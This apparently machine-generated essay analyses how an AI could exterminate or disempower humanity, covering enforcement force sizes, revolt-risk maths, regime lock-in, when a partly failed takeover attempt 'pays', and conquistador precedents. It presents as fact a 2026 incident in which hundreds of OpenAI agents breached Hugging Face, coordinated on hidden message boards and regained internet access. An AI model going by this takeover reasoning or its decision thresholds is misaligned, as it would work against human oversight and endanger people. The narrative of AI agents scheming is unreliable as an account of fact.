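An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from individual computers and coordinate that work without the internet. The nuclear option could be worse than useless if the AI had protected equipment and people didn't. The estimates for long blackouts suggest that losing power across a large country for a year might kill tens of millions of people.

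Vermeer excludes local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He also assumes the AI can survive without human maintainers. His results therefore don't rule out people stopping a weaker AI that runs in a few known places. They suggest that an AI is easiest to stop before it has spread, and that countries would need to agree on a plan beforehand.

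The harm a response would cause also affects how long leaders would take to decide. A president who believed that an AI was about to kill everyone might accept a blackout that killed millions. If the AI's goal seemed to be only control, and most people were still fed and safe, the same president would have good reason to wait for better evidence or try to negotiate. Leaders may therefore respond more slowly and mildly to disempowerment that leaves survivors than to extermination, even when the AI is equally hard to stop.

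### Would there be warning signs?

Some people hope that weaker AIs will misbehave first, giving humans time to prevent a takeover. The usual reply is that warnings don't guarantee a timely response. Signs of unrest often precede a revolution, but people can go from obeying to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together and win. AIs might likewise behave well, apart from scattered incidents, until they were strong enough to succeed.

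The comparison with revolutions is limited because we remember the ones that broke out, and governments may have prevented many others by responding to early signs. A group of AIs waiting for the right moment would also have to keep its intentions secret while people tested, retrained and replaced its members.

The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next one, so a warning did change behaviour. But staff had missed or dismissed earlier signs, and it took a real break-in to convince the company. If the agents had been preparing an irreversible attack, learning from it afterwards would not have helped.

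People also can't treat every sign as an emergency. Suppose a company gets 20 serious alarms a year, of which at most one is real. If it withdrew its best models for 19 days each time, as in June, the withdrawals would total 380 days, whereas one-day pauses would total 20. Warnings are much more useful when people have a reversible response ready that causes little disruption, because they can use it before they are sure the danger is real.

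The warning signs might also differ between the two outcomes. An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would first need enough robots and factories to sustain itself without people. Anyone could watch these appear over several years, though they might look like ordinary economic growth. An AI that meant to keep its human workers could do without most of that machinery, so the clearest early evidence might be inside computers and private conversations, where people would have to look for it.

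## Compare a single lethal strike with lasting enforcement

Exterminating humanity in a single strike would take very large resources at the start, followed by a search for survivors that would eventually end. Disempowering humanity and leaving survivors may take fewer resources at the start, but the AI would have to keep enforcing its control indefinitely.

Whether an AI can disempower or exterminate humanity depends on the most effort it must make at once, not on the total over centuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lethal strike requires 100 units of effort, and that the search for survivors requires 10 units in the first year and then half as much each year as the year before. The search adds at most 20 units, so the total never passes 120. Suppose also that taking control requires 40 units and enforcement requires 2 a year. After 40 years, disempowerment has also required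 120 units, and enforcement must continue. Yet an AI that can muster only 50 units at once could take control and keep it, but could never carry out the strike.

Enforcement may also take a smaller share of the AI's output over time. If it takes 1% in the first year and the resources it needs stay constant while output grows by 5% a year, it takes about 0.5% after 14 years and less than 0.01% after a century. The bigger problem for the AI is that a single successful revolt could end its control at any time.

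### The risk of revolt over centuries

If a successful revolt has the same probability r every year, the chance that control lasts t years is

(1 − r)ᵗ

If an AI has a 1% chance of losing control each year, it has a 37% chance of keeping control for a century and a 0.7% chance of keeping it for five centuries. To have a 90% chance of lasting five centuries, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.02%, or one in 4,700.

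The risk might well fall as control becomes established, because people who know how to run an army grow old, hidden weapons rust, and the AI learns which plots to look for. The table starts each case at 1% a year and shows how much the outcome depends on how the risk changes after that.

| Yearly risk of a successful revolt | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 500 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
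| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Halves every 50 years | 58% | 48% | 48% |
| Halves every 10 years | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Halves every 10 years until it reaches 0.1%, then stays there | 82% | 55% | 0% |

If the yearly risk keeps halving every decade, the risks add up to only about 15 percentage points, however long the AI rules. If it stops falling at any level above zero, the total grows without limit and control eventually fails. The dispute about permanent control is therefore about whether an AI could keep driving the risk down or whether some would always remain. The risk could even rise, since people would have generations to study the AI's habits and weaknesses.

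### How many enforcers would humanity need?

Estimates of the force needed for enforcement usually start from the number of soldiers and police per inhabitant. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) gives this ratio for past efforts to keep or restore order. It uses the whole population, rather than the number of rebels, because most of the force has to protect and control ordinary people. The last column of the table applies these ratios to 8.2 billion people.

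| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 people | Same ratio worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| American occupation force in Germany after the Second World War | 2.2 | 18 million |
| Police in the United States, 1993 | 2.3 | 19 million |
| Indian campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab | 5.7 | 47 million |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 54 million |
| British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland | About 20 | 164 million |

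The highest of these ratios, 20 per 1,000, became a rule of thumb. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) recounts that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Quinlivan used it to estimate that stabilising 25 million Iraqis would take 500,000 foreign troops. In 2006 an American field manual gave the same ratio as a minimum. Quinlivan had been more cautious in 1995, when he called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and described a large enough force as necessary but not sufficient.

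Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, tested the rule on 41 counterinsurgency campaigns. They estimated a 50% chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 people, about 55% with 20, and 75% with 40. Worldwide, 16 per 1,000 would be 131 million troops, and 40 per 1,000 would be 328 million. Other research organisations had found no relationship between troop density and success. Kneece and colleagues found one partly because they counted only the population where the fighting took place, and treated a campaign as successful if the government's side avoided military defeat. Even so, three campaigns with more than 50 troops per 1,000 people failed.

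A foreign army also needs more soldiers than it has in the field, because soldiers have to rest and retrain. Quinlivan calculates that if a fifth of a force is deployed at a time, on six-month tours, each soldier gets two years between tours. At that ratio, an army that kept 164 million people deployed would need 820 million members, a tenth of humanity. Local police who go home every evening don't need this reserve, and robots don't either, though they spend time under repair.

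Germany may be more relevant than Malaya for an AI that has already won. One constable for every 450 civilians was enough there because the country had surrendered and the force had limited aims, such as keeping public order and controlling the black market. But that ratio does not guarantee control. The United Nations had the same ratio in Cambodia, where it had no presence outside the large towns and, in Quinlivan's judgement, no plausible ability to coerce anyone.

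### What surveillance could replace

Enforcers watch people, work out who is dangerous and physically stop them. An AI could do much of the watching and analysis without soldiers. If those tasks made up half the work of 164 million enforcers, the rest would still require 82 million people. If they made up 90%, the rest would require about 16 million, fewer than it would take to police the whole world at the American ratio.

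There is some evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinese police agencies that bought facial-recognition systems. Agencies buy more of these systems where they expect trouble, so simply comparing unrest between places would be misleading. The study instead looked at weather that tends to bring people out to protest, since police can't control the weather. Such weather led to less unrest in places where police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other parts of government had no such effect. The agencies with more AI also hired fewer police afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

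This supports the idea that AI can replace some enforcers, but it doesn't show how many. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that China owes its stability mainly to AI, and the cameras worked alongside a large human police force. Cameras that recognise protesters in a square may also be of little use against six engineers who meet in a kitchen.

The number of officers an AI would need for enforcement depends heavily on its error rate. If it watched 8.2 billion people and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them each day, it would produce 8.2 million daily false alarms. If each took two officers half a day to check, the false alarms alone would occupy 8.2 million officers. With one error per 100,000 people, they would occupy 82,000. An AI could avoid this work by punishing people without checking, but that would give innocent people a reason to rebel.

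Enforcement also requires people or robots to make arrests. There are far too few capable robots today, so an AI would have to rely on human officers. Because they can refuse, it would have to guard against its own enforcers as well as everybody else.

### What has ended totalitarian rule

Force ratios can't show how long control would last, but the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century offer some evidence. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing about such regimes is that the main ones were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* similarly names war, resistance and failed succession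 as the typical causes of collapse.

Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky. He thinks the answer depends mainly on succession, because a regime lasts only if each new leader still believes in it. A closed country could shield its future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. If it opens up enough to compete, the next generation sees that people live better elsewhere and may lose faith. A world government would have no rivals and so would not face this dilemma, which is why Caplan regards it as the great political danger. He also expects conflict within the ruling party to destabilise most totalitarian regimes, and wrote on Econlib that George Orwell greatly underrated this conflict.

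An AI that controlled the world would escape several of these dangers, because it would have no foreign armies to fear and no richer neighbour for its subjects to envy, and it wouldn't grow old. One reader of Caplan's 2005 post pointed to ancient Egypt as a regime that lasted very long without outside pressure to change. Another noted that a world ruler couldn't blame a foreign enemy, which is the despot's favourite excuse. Losing that excuse would matter to a ruler who needs popular support, but much less to an AI that can enforce its orders without it.

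Resistance and splits within the regime would still be possible. An AI government might contain many systems with different aims, and they could come into conflict as party factions do.

### Could AI make a regime permanent?

*AGI and lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that AI could remove even these risks. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can, would make it technically feasible for a regime to preserve a detailed description of its values perfectly. It argues that AGI would also make it technically feasible to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

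The argument starts from the premise that each generation of officials understands its founders' wishes a little differently, while a computer can store an AI's values exactly and correct any errors. Suppose each of three copies of a file has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted at a given point between checks, and the computer accepts whatever two copies agree on. An error survives only if two copies fail at the same point, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. The regime could store copies in many places, so no single disaster would destroy them all.

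Besides the file, the regime needs loyal staff to govern. AGI systems could serve as its police, soldiers and officials, and if all of them shared its values, no successor would lose faith in the regime and no soldiers would mutiny. When something happened that the founders hadn't foreseen, the regime could consult a fresh copy of the original AI, which would keep the regime's values from drifting over centuries of small decisions. If it also had no serious military rival, very little could overthrow it.

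Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this would be feasible, not that it will happen. The regime could have almost any values, including good ones. A misaligned AI could use the same methods to preserve its own aims, and it would have an advantage over a human dictator, who must first make AI loyal. But if it tried to build a more capable successor, it would face the alignment problem that its developers had failed to solve.

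The main weakness is how reliable such a regime would have to be. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of collapse of about one in 9.5 million. Nobody could confirm such a figure from experience. Even after 300 years without a successful revolt, a yearly risk of 1% would still be just about believable, because a regime with that risk has about a 5% chance of lasting that long. The claim therefore rests on reasoning about how the system would work, and a mistake in that reasoning might stay hidden for centuries. Guards that are identical copies would also share flaws, so a trick that deceived one might deceive them all.

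Others who take the idea seriously also have doubts. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in, the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, as one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". A contributor to the forum discussion *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* asks what a ruling elite would gain by maintaining such a state for thousands of years.

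That objection is stronger against a human tyranny than against an AI's. Human rulers might get bored, relent or find that freer subjects made them richer. An AI that wants people out of its way has a reason to keep them powerless for as long as they are a threat. Bales suggests that an AI might disempower humanity for a while, become so capable that it has nothing to fear or gain from people, and then leave them alone. People would then be freer in their daily lives, but they would remain disempowered if they still couldn't reverse the AI's control.

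### Forbidding a few things or directing everyone's life

Most of these estimates assume the enforcer wants to control a whole population. An AI might only need to stop people from doing a few things, such as building a rival AI, making weapons that could destroy its machines or getting into its data centres. Bales compares this to how governments already restrict access to some technologies. Under this narrow enforcement, people could still choose their own jobs, religions and mayors.

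In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan writes that the governments of Russia, Germany, China and other countries killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. This suggests that a ruler who doesn't care what people believe can stay in power with far less brutality.

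Military research supports this. According to *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, campaigns to protect and coerce a whole population need more troops per inhabitant than campaigns aimed only at the insurgents. Foreign forces also needed fewer troops when trying to win people over than when relying on coercion. An AI that left people alone might therefore face less resistance, as well as having less to do.

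Suppose 20 million people (an invented number) had the skills or equipment to do something on the forbidden list. The AI would need 400,000 enforcers to control them at 20 per 1,000 people, or two million at one for every ten. Both figures are far below 164 million.

Narrow enforcement works only while the forbidden activities are rare and easy to recognise. Today, advanced chips come from very few factories, so an AI could prevent most attempts to build a powerful rival by controlling those factories. If people found ways to train capable AI on ordinary computers, the controlling AI would have to watch billions of machines. An AI that depends on human labour would also have to prevent strikes, which means supervising far more people.

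How much enforcement an AI needs also depends on its goals. Bales points out that if its goals are unlimited, even slight interference reduces how fully it can achieve them, so it might repress people over very minor threats. Such an AI would need many more enforcers than one that could tolerate some sabotage, and it would provoke more of the resistance it was trying to prevent.

### Is lasting control an extra ability?

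If the AI took power by defeating organised resistance, keeping up narrow enforcement for ever would probably require little more than getting through the first few years. The AI would already have shown that it can detect and overcome armies and governments, and its opponents would have lost most of what made them dangerous. Suppose the chance of a successful revolt is 20% in the first year after the takeover and halves each year after that. Control then has a 65% chance of lasting for ever, and nearly all of the danger falls in the first five years.

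Lasting enforcement could require an extra ability from an AI that won by a method it can't repeat. An AI that used a single hidden flaw to disable every army at once would need another way to keep control after people repaired the flaw, as would one that deceived its way into power once the deception was discovered. One that depended on a threat would have to keep the threat believable. These AIs might be able to take over the world but not hold it for a year.

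Directing every person's whole life or ruling for millions of years would be much harder than taking over, and disempowerment requires neither. An evaluator therefore shouldn't wait for evidence that a model could do either before treating it as a danger.

Even an AI with poor long-term prospects might have enough time to improve them. If its risk of losing control is a constant 1% a year, it has a 74% chance of keeping control for 30 years. If it spent those years building robots and power plants, it could stop depending on human workers and make any later revolt much less likely to succeed. It would also have much of what it needed to kill everyone, if it decided that guarding them was no longer worthwhile.

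## Work out what a partly successful attempt would leave

An AI that tried to exterminate or disempower humanity might only partly succeed. What happened next would depend on which people could still act, whether the AI was still running and whether anyone knew that an AI was responsible. The table compares four such results.

| Result | Who could still act | Could the AI keep running? | Would people know the cause? |
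|---|---|---|---|
| A lethal attempt kills few people | Almost every government, army and company | Only if people failed to trace the deaths to it or couldn't reach all its copies | Perhaps not, since the deaths might look like an accident, a natural disaster or another country's attack |
| A lethal attempt kills most people | Scattered communities and perhaps a few weakened states | Only if it was self-sufficient | Some might guess, but few could investigate |
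| A bid for control fails openly | Almost everyone, now on guard | Probably not for long, unless it had hidden copies | They would know an AI was involved, but might think a person had directed it |
| A bid for control leaves the AI with some territory, institutions or computing | Everyone outside what it holds | Yes, while it had power, parts and any workers it needed | Yes if it held territory, but perhaps not if it secretly held a ministry or a data centre |

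### When most people die but not everyone

An attack that killed 99.9% of humanity would fail to exterminate it, because the 8.2 million survivors could recover. But they would have lost nearly everything that organised resistance depends on, and a self-sufficient AI might face little threat from them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that avoiding one permanent outcome doesn't mean avoiding the others.

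Recovery could also take too long to matter. Suppose only 5,000 people survive, all in one place and with enough to eat. If their number grows by 2% a year, about as fast as the world's population has ever grown, the time they need to reach one million is

ln(1,000,000 / 5,000) / ln(1.02) ≈ 270 years

At 1% a year, the survivors' descendants would need about 530 years. If an AI's output grew by 5% a year, it would be more than 500,000 times as large after 270 years. The descendants could therefore save the species without ever coming close to being able to challenge the AI.

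Killing all but a few million people would be neither extermination nor disempowerment that leaves a large part of humanity alive. It would be a third way to disempower people, and it might demand less of a self-sufficient AI than the other two. Unlike extermination, it could succeed even if the AI missed millions of people, and the AI would have about a thousandth of today's population to guard. But the AI would still need to be able to reach and kill almost everyone.

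The same attack would ruin an AI that still depended on human industry. If the AI needed 20 million workers to keep running, the 8.2 million survivors would be too few even if all of them worked for it. Growing at 2% a year, they would reach 20 million after 45 years, decades after the AI's processors had failed. The survivors would be desperately poor, but no AI would control them. So an evaluator can't tell from the death toll alone whether such an attack would leave humanity disempowered.

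### When an attempt pays despite probable failure

An AI that isn't sure of winning has to compare an attempt with waiting. Suppose success is worth 100, waiting is worth 40 and failure is worth 0. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure what a real AI would gain or lose. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 100p, which beats waiting only when p is above 40%.

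Now suppose that failure leaves the AI with a foothold worth 30, such as a government it controls or copies of itself that nobody can reach. An attempt then pays if

100p + 30(1 − p) > 40

which is true when p is above about 14%. A foothold could be worth 30 just because it gave the AI a 30% chance of winning later. If only half of all failures left one, failure would be worth 15 on average, and the AI would need a 29% chance of success.

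The value of waiting matters just as much. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might value waiting at only 10. With no foothold, it would need a chance of success above 10%. With a foothold worth 30, even an attempt certain to fail would be better than waiting. But failure might be worse for the AI than ceasing to exist. If failure led developers to train every later model against the AI's aims, and the AI valued that outcome at −20, the original threshold would rise from 40% to 50%.

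If an AI still needs people, a partly successful bid for control seems more likely to leave it with something useful than a partly successful attempt at extermination. It might end up controlling a ministry or a few data centres whose staff still come to work. A partly successful attempt to kill everyone would either leave most people alive to hunt for it or kill the workers it needed. A self-sufficient AI could gain more from the attempt at extermination, because killing 99.9% of people might be worth nearly as much to it as killing everyone.

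An evaluator who worries only about models that would probably succeed therefore sets the danger threshold too high. In the foothold example, a model with a 15% chance of success would already have reason to try.

### Several weaker AIs

Failed attempts could kill a great many people even if no AI ever takes over. Redwood Research argues that the more different rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass deaths. An AI that had taken only part of the world's power might also kill most people to protect what it held.

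The risk can build up even when each attempt will probably do no harm. Suppose ten AIs each make one independent attempt to take over, with a 2% chance of succeeding, a 10% chance of failing but killing millions, and an 88% chance of failing harmlessly. The chance that none of the ten succeeds is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The chance that all ten fail harmlessly is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. The difference, about 54%, is the chance that humanity keeps control but loses millions of people in at least one failed attempt.

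The attempts may not be independent, because people could learn from the first disaster. If they prevented every further attempt after the first deadly failure, the chance of a takeover would fall from 18% to 12%. But a deadly failure would still come first in 60% of cases, so learning from disasters would do much less to prevent deaths than to prevent a takeover. Redwood Research also notes that some measures might reduce these deaths even if they couldn't prevent a takeover in the long run.

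The example assumes that ten AIs would want to try, but weaker systems may have good reasons not to. Each would risk exposure for a small chance of success, and might do better by cooperating with people. Still, the more AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one has little to lose by failing.

### What people would think had happened

People can learn from a failed attempt only if they understand what they have seen. In the Hugging Face incident, one early sign of trouble inside OpenAI was that the company's agents used an internal software service so heavily that it stopped working. Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase a message board the agents had made there. The people leading the response didn't know the board existed or how much the agents were using it to work together. On 8 July, the day the rebuilt service was ready,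 agents regained access to the internet and set up another board.

People could likewise deal with a failed bid for power as a technical fault and leave the AI free to try again.

Hugging Face misread the incident differently. It already knew when it announced the break-in that an AI system had carried out the attack, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to an unknown attacker and suggests that this attacker had used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model. The company reported the intrusion to the police. Even after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, the two companies described different routes into the system, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

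Suspecting a human attacker was a reasonable mistake, because people had directed nearly all hacking until then. The same mistake could be dangerous after a takeover attempt, because people who thought a criminal or a foreign government was using the AI would look for the culprit when they needed to look for other copies of the AI.

The scale of the attack took longer to establish. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR published an investigation in late August, which found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, rather than one or two. Around 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In a real bid for control, an underestimate like that could leave hundreds of agents running after people thought they had won.

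Investigators may also need AI to work out what an AI has done. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran a model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. If the available models shared the rogue AI's aims or flaws, investigators couldn't rely on their analysis.

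Deaths might be harder still to trace to an AI. RAND ran ten exercises about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Smith and colleagues report that the 119 participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Such systems would help people respond, but detecting an outbreak early doesn't show whether an AI, a government or chance caused it.

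Governments could make matters worse by accusing each other too soon, which was also a danger in the *Infinite Potential* exercises. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that countries set up a technical channel in advance and use it to exchange evidence before publicly blaming anyone.

### Would a visible failure unite people against AI?

Alarm about AI can change policy quickly. President Trump took office in 2025 promising to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, because those models had become so good at finding security flaws. That was before the Hugging Face incident, and officials were worried about what the models could do, rather than anything they had done on their own.

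Lawmakers, companies and regulators responded to the incidents of the following months. On 23 July a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. In September six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety. In October three US agencies published ten practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, and the European Union's AI Office opened an investigation after judging OpenAI's account of the incident insufficient.

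Most of these measures were voluntary. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board members, but that the accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the same day, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. The agencies' ten practices are also voluntary, according to Townsend's (2026) *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

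The Kill Switch Act would be tougher, since it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that its draft was dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the incident gave its sponsors a new argument for a bill they had already drafted. The bill would also require companies to report certain serious events, but only if they happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, so it might not have counted.

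Companies have also been slow to tell others about failures. Fischer and Presta report in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but Fischer and Presta write that no breakout has clearly met the definition.

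These reactions are weak evidence about what people would do after an attempt that killed thousands. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and governments often tolerate risks after a near miss that they would not tolerate after a disaster. An open bid for control would be much harder to dismiss as a testing accident. But the incidents do suggest that people who see the same warning won't necessarily act together. None of the accord's signatories is Chinese, for example.

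*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that even a frightening warning might not slow the race to build advanced AI. A global disaster would harm both companies, whichever finished first, so learning that it would be worse than expected gives neither much reason to let the other win. The warning could even speed up a company that trusts its own AI more than its rival's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company thinks its AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 10% chance. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm, finishing first reduces the expected harm by 5 units. If a warning convinces the company that a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, finishing first reduces the expected harm by 50.

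On this argument, a warning helps only if it is severe enough to make governments change companies' incentives, for instance by making them pay for the harm they cause. The voluntary accord did not do that. OpenAI's behaviour fits the theory less well. In August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of one kind, at what it called significant cost, although no law required it to. This may be weaker evidence of how its competitors would act, because OpenAI's own models had just caused an incident and competitors could keep going while it waited.

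## Check the comparison against conquests and genocides

Nobody has ever disempowered or exterminated all of humanity, but small groups have conquered empires, and governments have tried to destroy whole peoples. These cases show what conquest and mass killing have depended on, and whether they depended on the same things. An AI might not need everything those groups and governments needed.

### Three conquests

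*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that a small AI might take over the world without overwhelming technology, because three European commanders did something similar on a smaller scale in the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027 five years later, said he was not a historian and hadn't studied the cases in detail.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He had about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. On the way inland he fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. In Tenochtitlan, the capital of more than 200,000 people, he took the emperor hostage and tried to govern through him. In mid-1520 the inhabitants rebelled and drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses. Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city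 hostile to the Aztecs, organised a wider uprising and took the capital the next year.

Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. He then allied with some Inca generals, took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the city.

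Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, wanted to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the main ports, and he left the empires behind them alone. He had more support from home than the two Spaniards, but some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. His attack on Aden failed in 1513, and he didn't secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515, so Kokotajlo's claim that he had completed his plan by 1513 is too generous.

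| Commander | Europeans | Local help | Main gains | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | About 500 at the start | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final assault | Tenochtitlan, 1521 | Maya kingdoms to the south-east held out until 1697 |
| Pizarro | 168 at the start | Inca generals and puppet emperors | Cuzco, 1533 | Spanish control was complete in 1572 |
| Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Local forces in many battles and garrisons | Goa, 1510; Malacca, 1511; Hormuz, 1515 | Portugal held Hormuz for a century and Goa until 1961 |

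### Who did the fighting

By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1% of his army. The rest were indigenous warriors. Although the Spanish force leading it was small, the whole army may have been about as large as the one it defeated.

Kokotajlo doesn't dispute this, and his later account of conquest depends on it. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror only has to be strong enough to win the next fight, not to defeat everyone at once.

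In the discussion of that talk, a reader drew on *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, to point out that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to each other and wanted allies against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans may have thought they were using the Spaniards. After the conquest, the Spaniards left most local rulers in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. They didn't speak the local languages at first. They gave the Tlaxcalans a favoured status, though according to Kokotajlo they later broke their treaties and dominated their allies too.

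An AI that followed this pattern would need to find people with a grievance and offer them something. It would not need to supply an army or a civil service. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, rather than one between humans and robots. In this scenario, the side with the advisers wins, and by then the advisers are the real rulers.

Kokotajlo also notes that the conquerors were fighting each other. Cortés was defying his superiors, who sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. Pizarro's men fought a civil war in the middle of the conquest of Peru. If their enemies couldn't exploit these divisions, people might not be able to exploit divisions between AIs. But Kokotajlo finds this astonishing and can only partly explain it, so it is a weak basis for predicting how rival AIs would behave.

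Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to the Europeans' somewhat better technology and much greater experience. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Incas had never met anyone who would ask for an audience with the emperor in order to kidnap him. No AI has experience of taking over the world, but Kokotajlo thinks greater intelligence might make up for that. People would also have no experience of resisting an AI takeover.

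### How much was disease?

Kokotajlo's critics think Old World diseases were the main reason the conquests succeeded. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war over the succession that Pizarro exploited. By one estimate, smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Incas within a few years. A state that loses 90% of its people may lose far more than 90% of its power, because the survivors no longer have officers, officials or enough food.

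Kokotajlo replies that a 90% loss would turn an empire 10,000 times the size of the invading force into one 1,000 times its size, which would still be remarkable to conquer. He also points out that Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him. For a while he added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. The critics answer that seizing ports isn't the same as conquering a civilisation. They add that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where disease favoured the inhabitants, until the late nineteenth century.

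The order of events in Mexico suggests that disease explains only part of the Spanish conquest. Cortés captured the emperor in November 1519, months before smallpox reached the country, so disease can't explain how he got that far. But he then lost Tenochtitlan and retook it only after the epidemic. Smallpox also killed his allies, while most of the Spaniards were immune, which must have made the surviving allies easier to dominate.

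Better weapons alone probably don't explain why the Spanish defeated the Aztecs. Many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and the Aztecs came close to wiping them out several times.

If the critics are right, the conquests are still a precedent for disempowerment, but through mass death, like Sable's pandemic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rather than through clever diplomacy. An AI would be immune to any disease, as most of the Spaniards were to smallpox. The conquests would not be a precedent for extermination, because tens of millions of indigenous people live in the Americas today, even though epidemics, war and forced labour killed most of the population over the following century.

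### Famous successes and forgotten failures

People remember conquerors who won, so a list of famous conquests makes conquest look easier than it was. Kokotajlo responds that his examples came from one small part of Europe within a single generation, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He had not heard of the third example, Albuquerque, when he started writing. He predicted that a third case would exist, looked for one and found it the same morning. This is better than choosing three winners from the whole of history, but he was looking for a success, and he might have found failures just as quickly if he had looked for them.

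When someone asked him about failures, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier led the force sent to arrest Cortés, commanded what may be the most instructive one. He took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four lived to reach Mexico City, although the expedition had much the same weapons and background as the men who conquered Mexico.

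Cortés and Pizarro each faced an empire with a single ruler. People across a huge territory obeyed his orders, and many of them wanted to be rid of him. Narváez found no such empire to capture. The Maya had no common emperor, and the Spaniards had to defeat their kingdoms separately, the last of them 176 years after the fall of Tenochtitlan.

Like the Maya, today's world has no single ruler. It has nearly two hundred governments, nine of them with nuclear weapons. An AI would therefore face the same problem the Spaniards faced with the Maya, unless those governments depended on shared systems that it could seize as Pizarro seized the Inca emperor.

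### The Dutch surrender of 1940

The Existential Risk Observatory's example of a conquest with few deaths also needs a more complete death toll. Its estimate that about 0.01% of the Dutch died counts only the 1,150 people killed in the bombing of Rotterdam, out of a population of 9 million.

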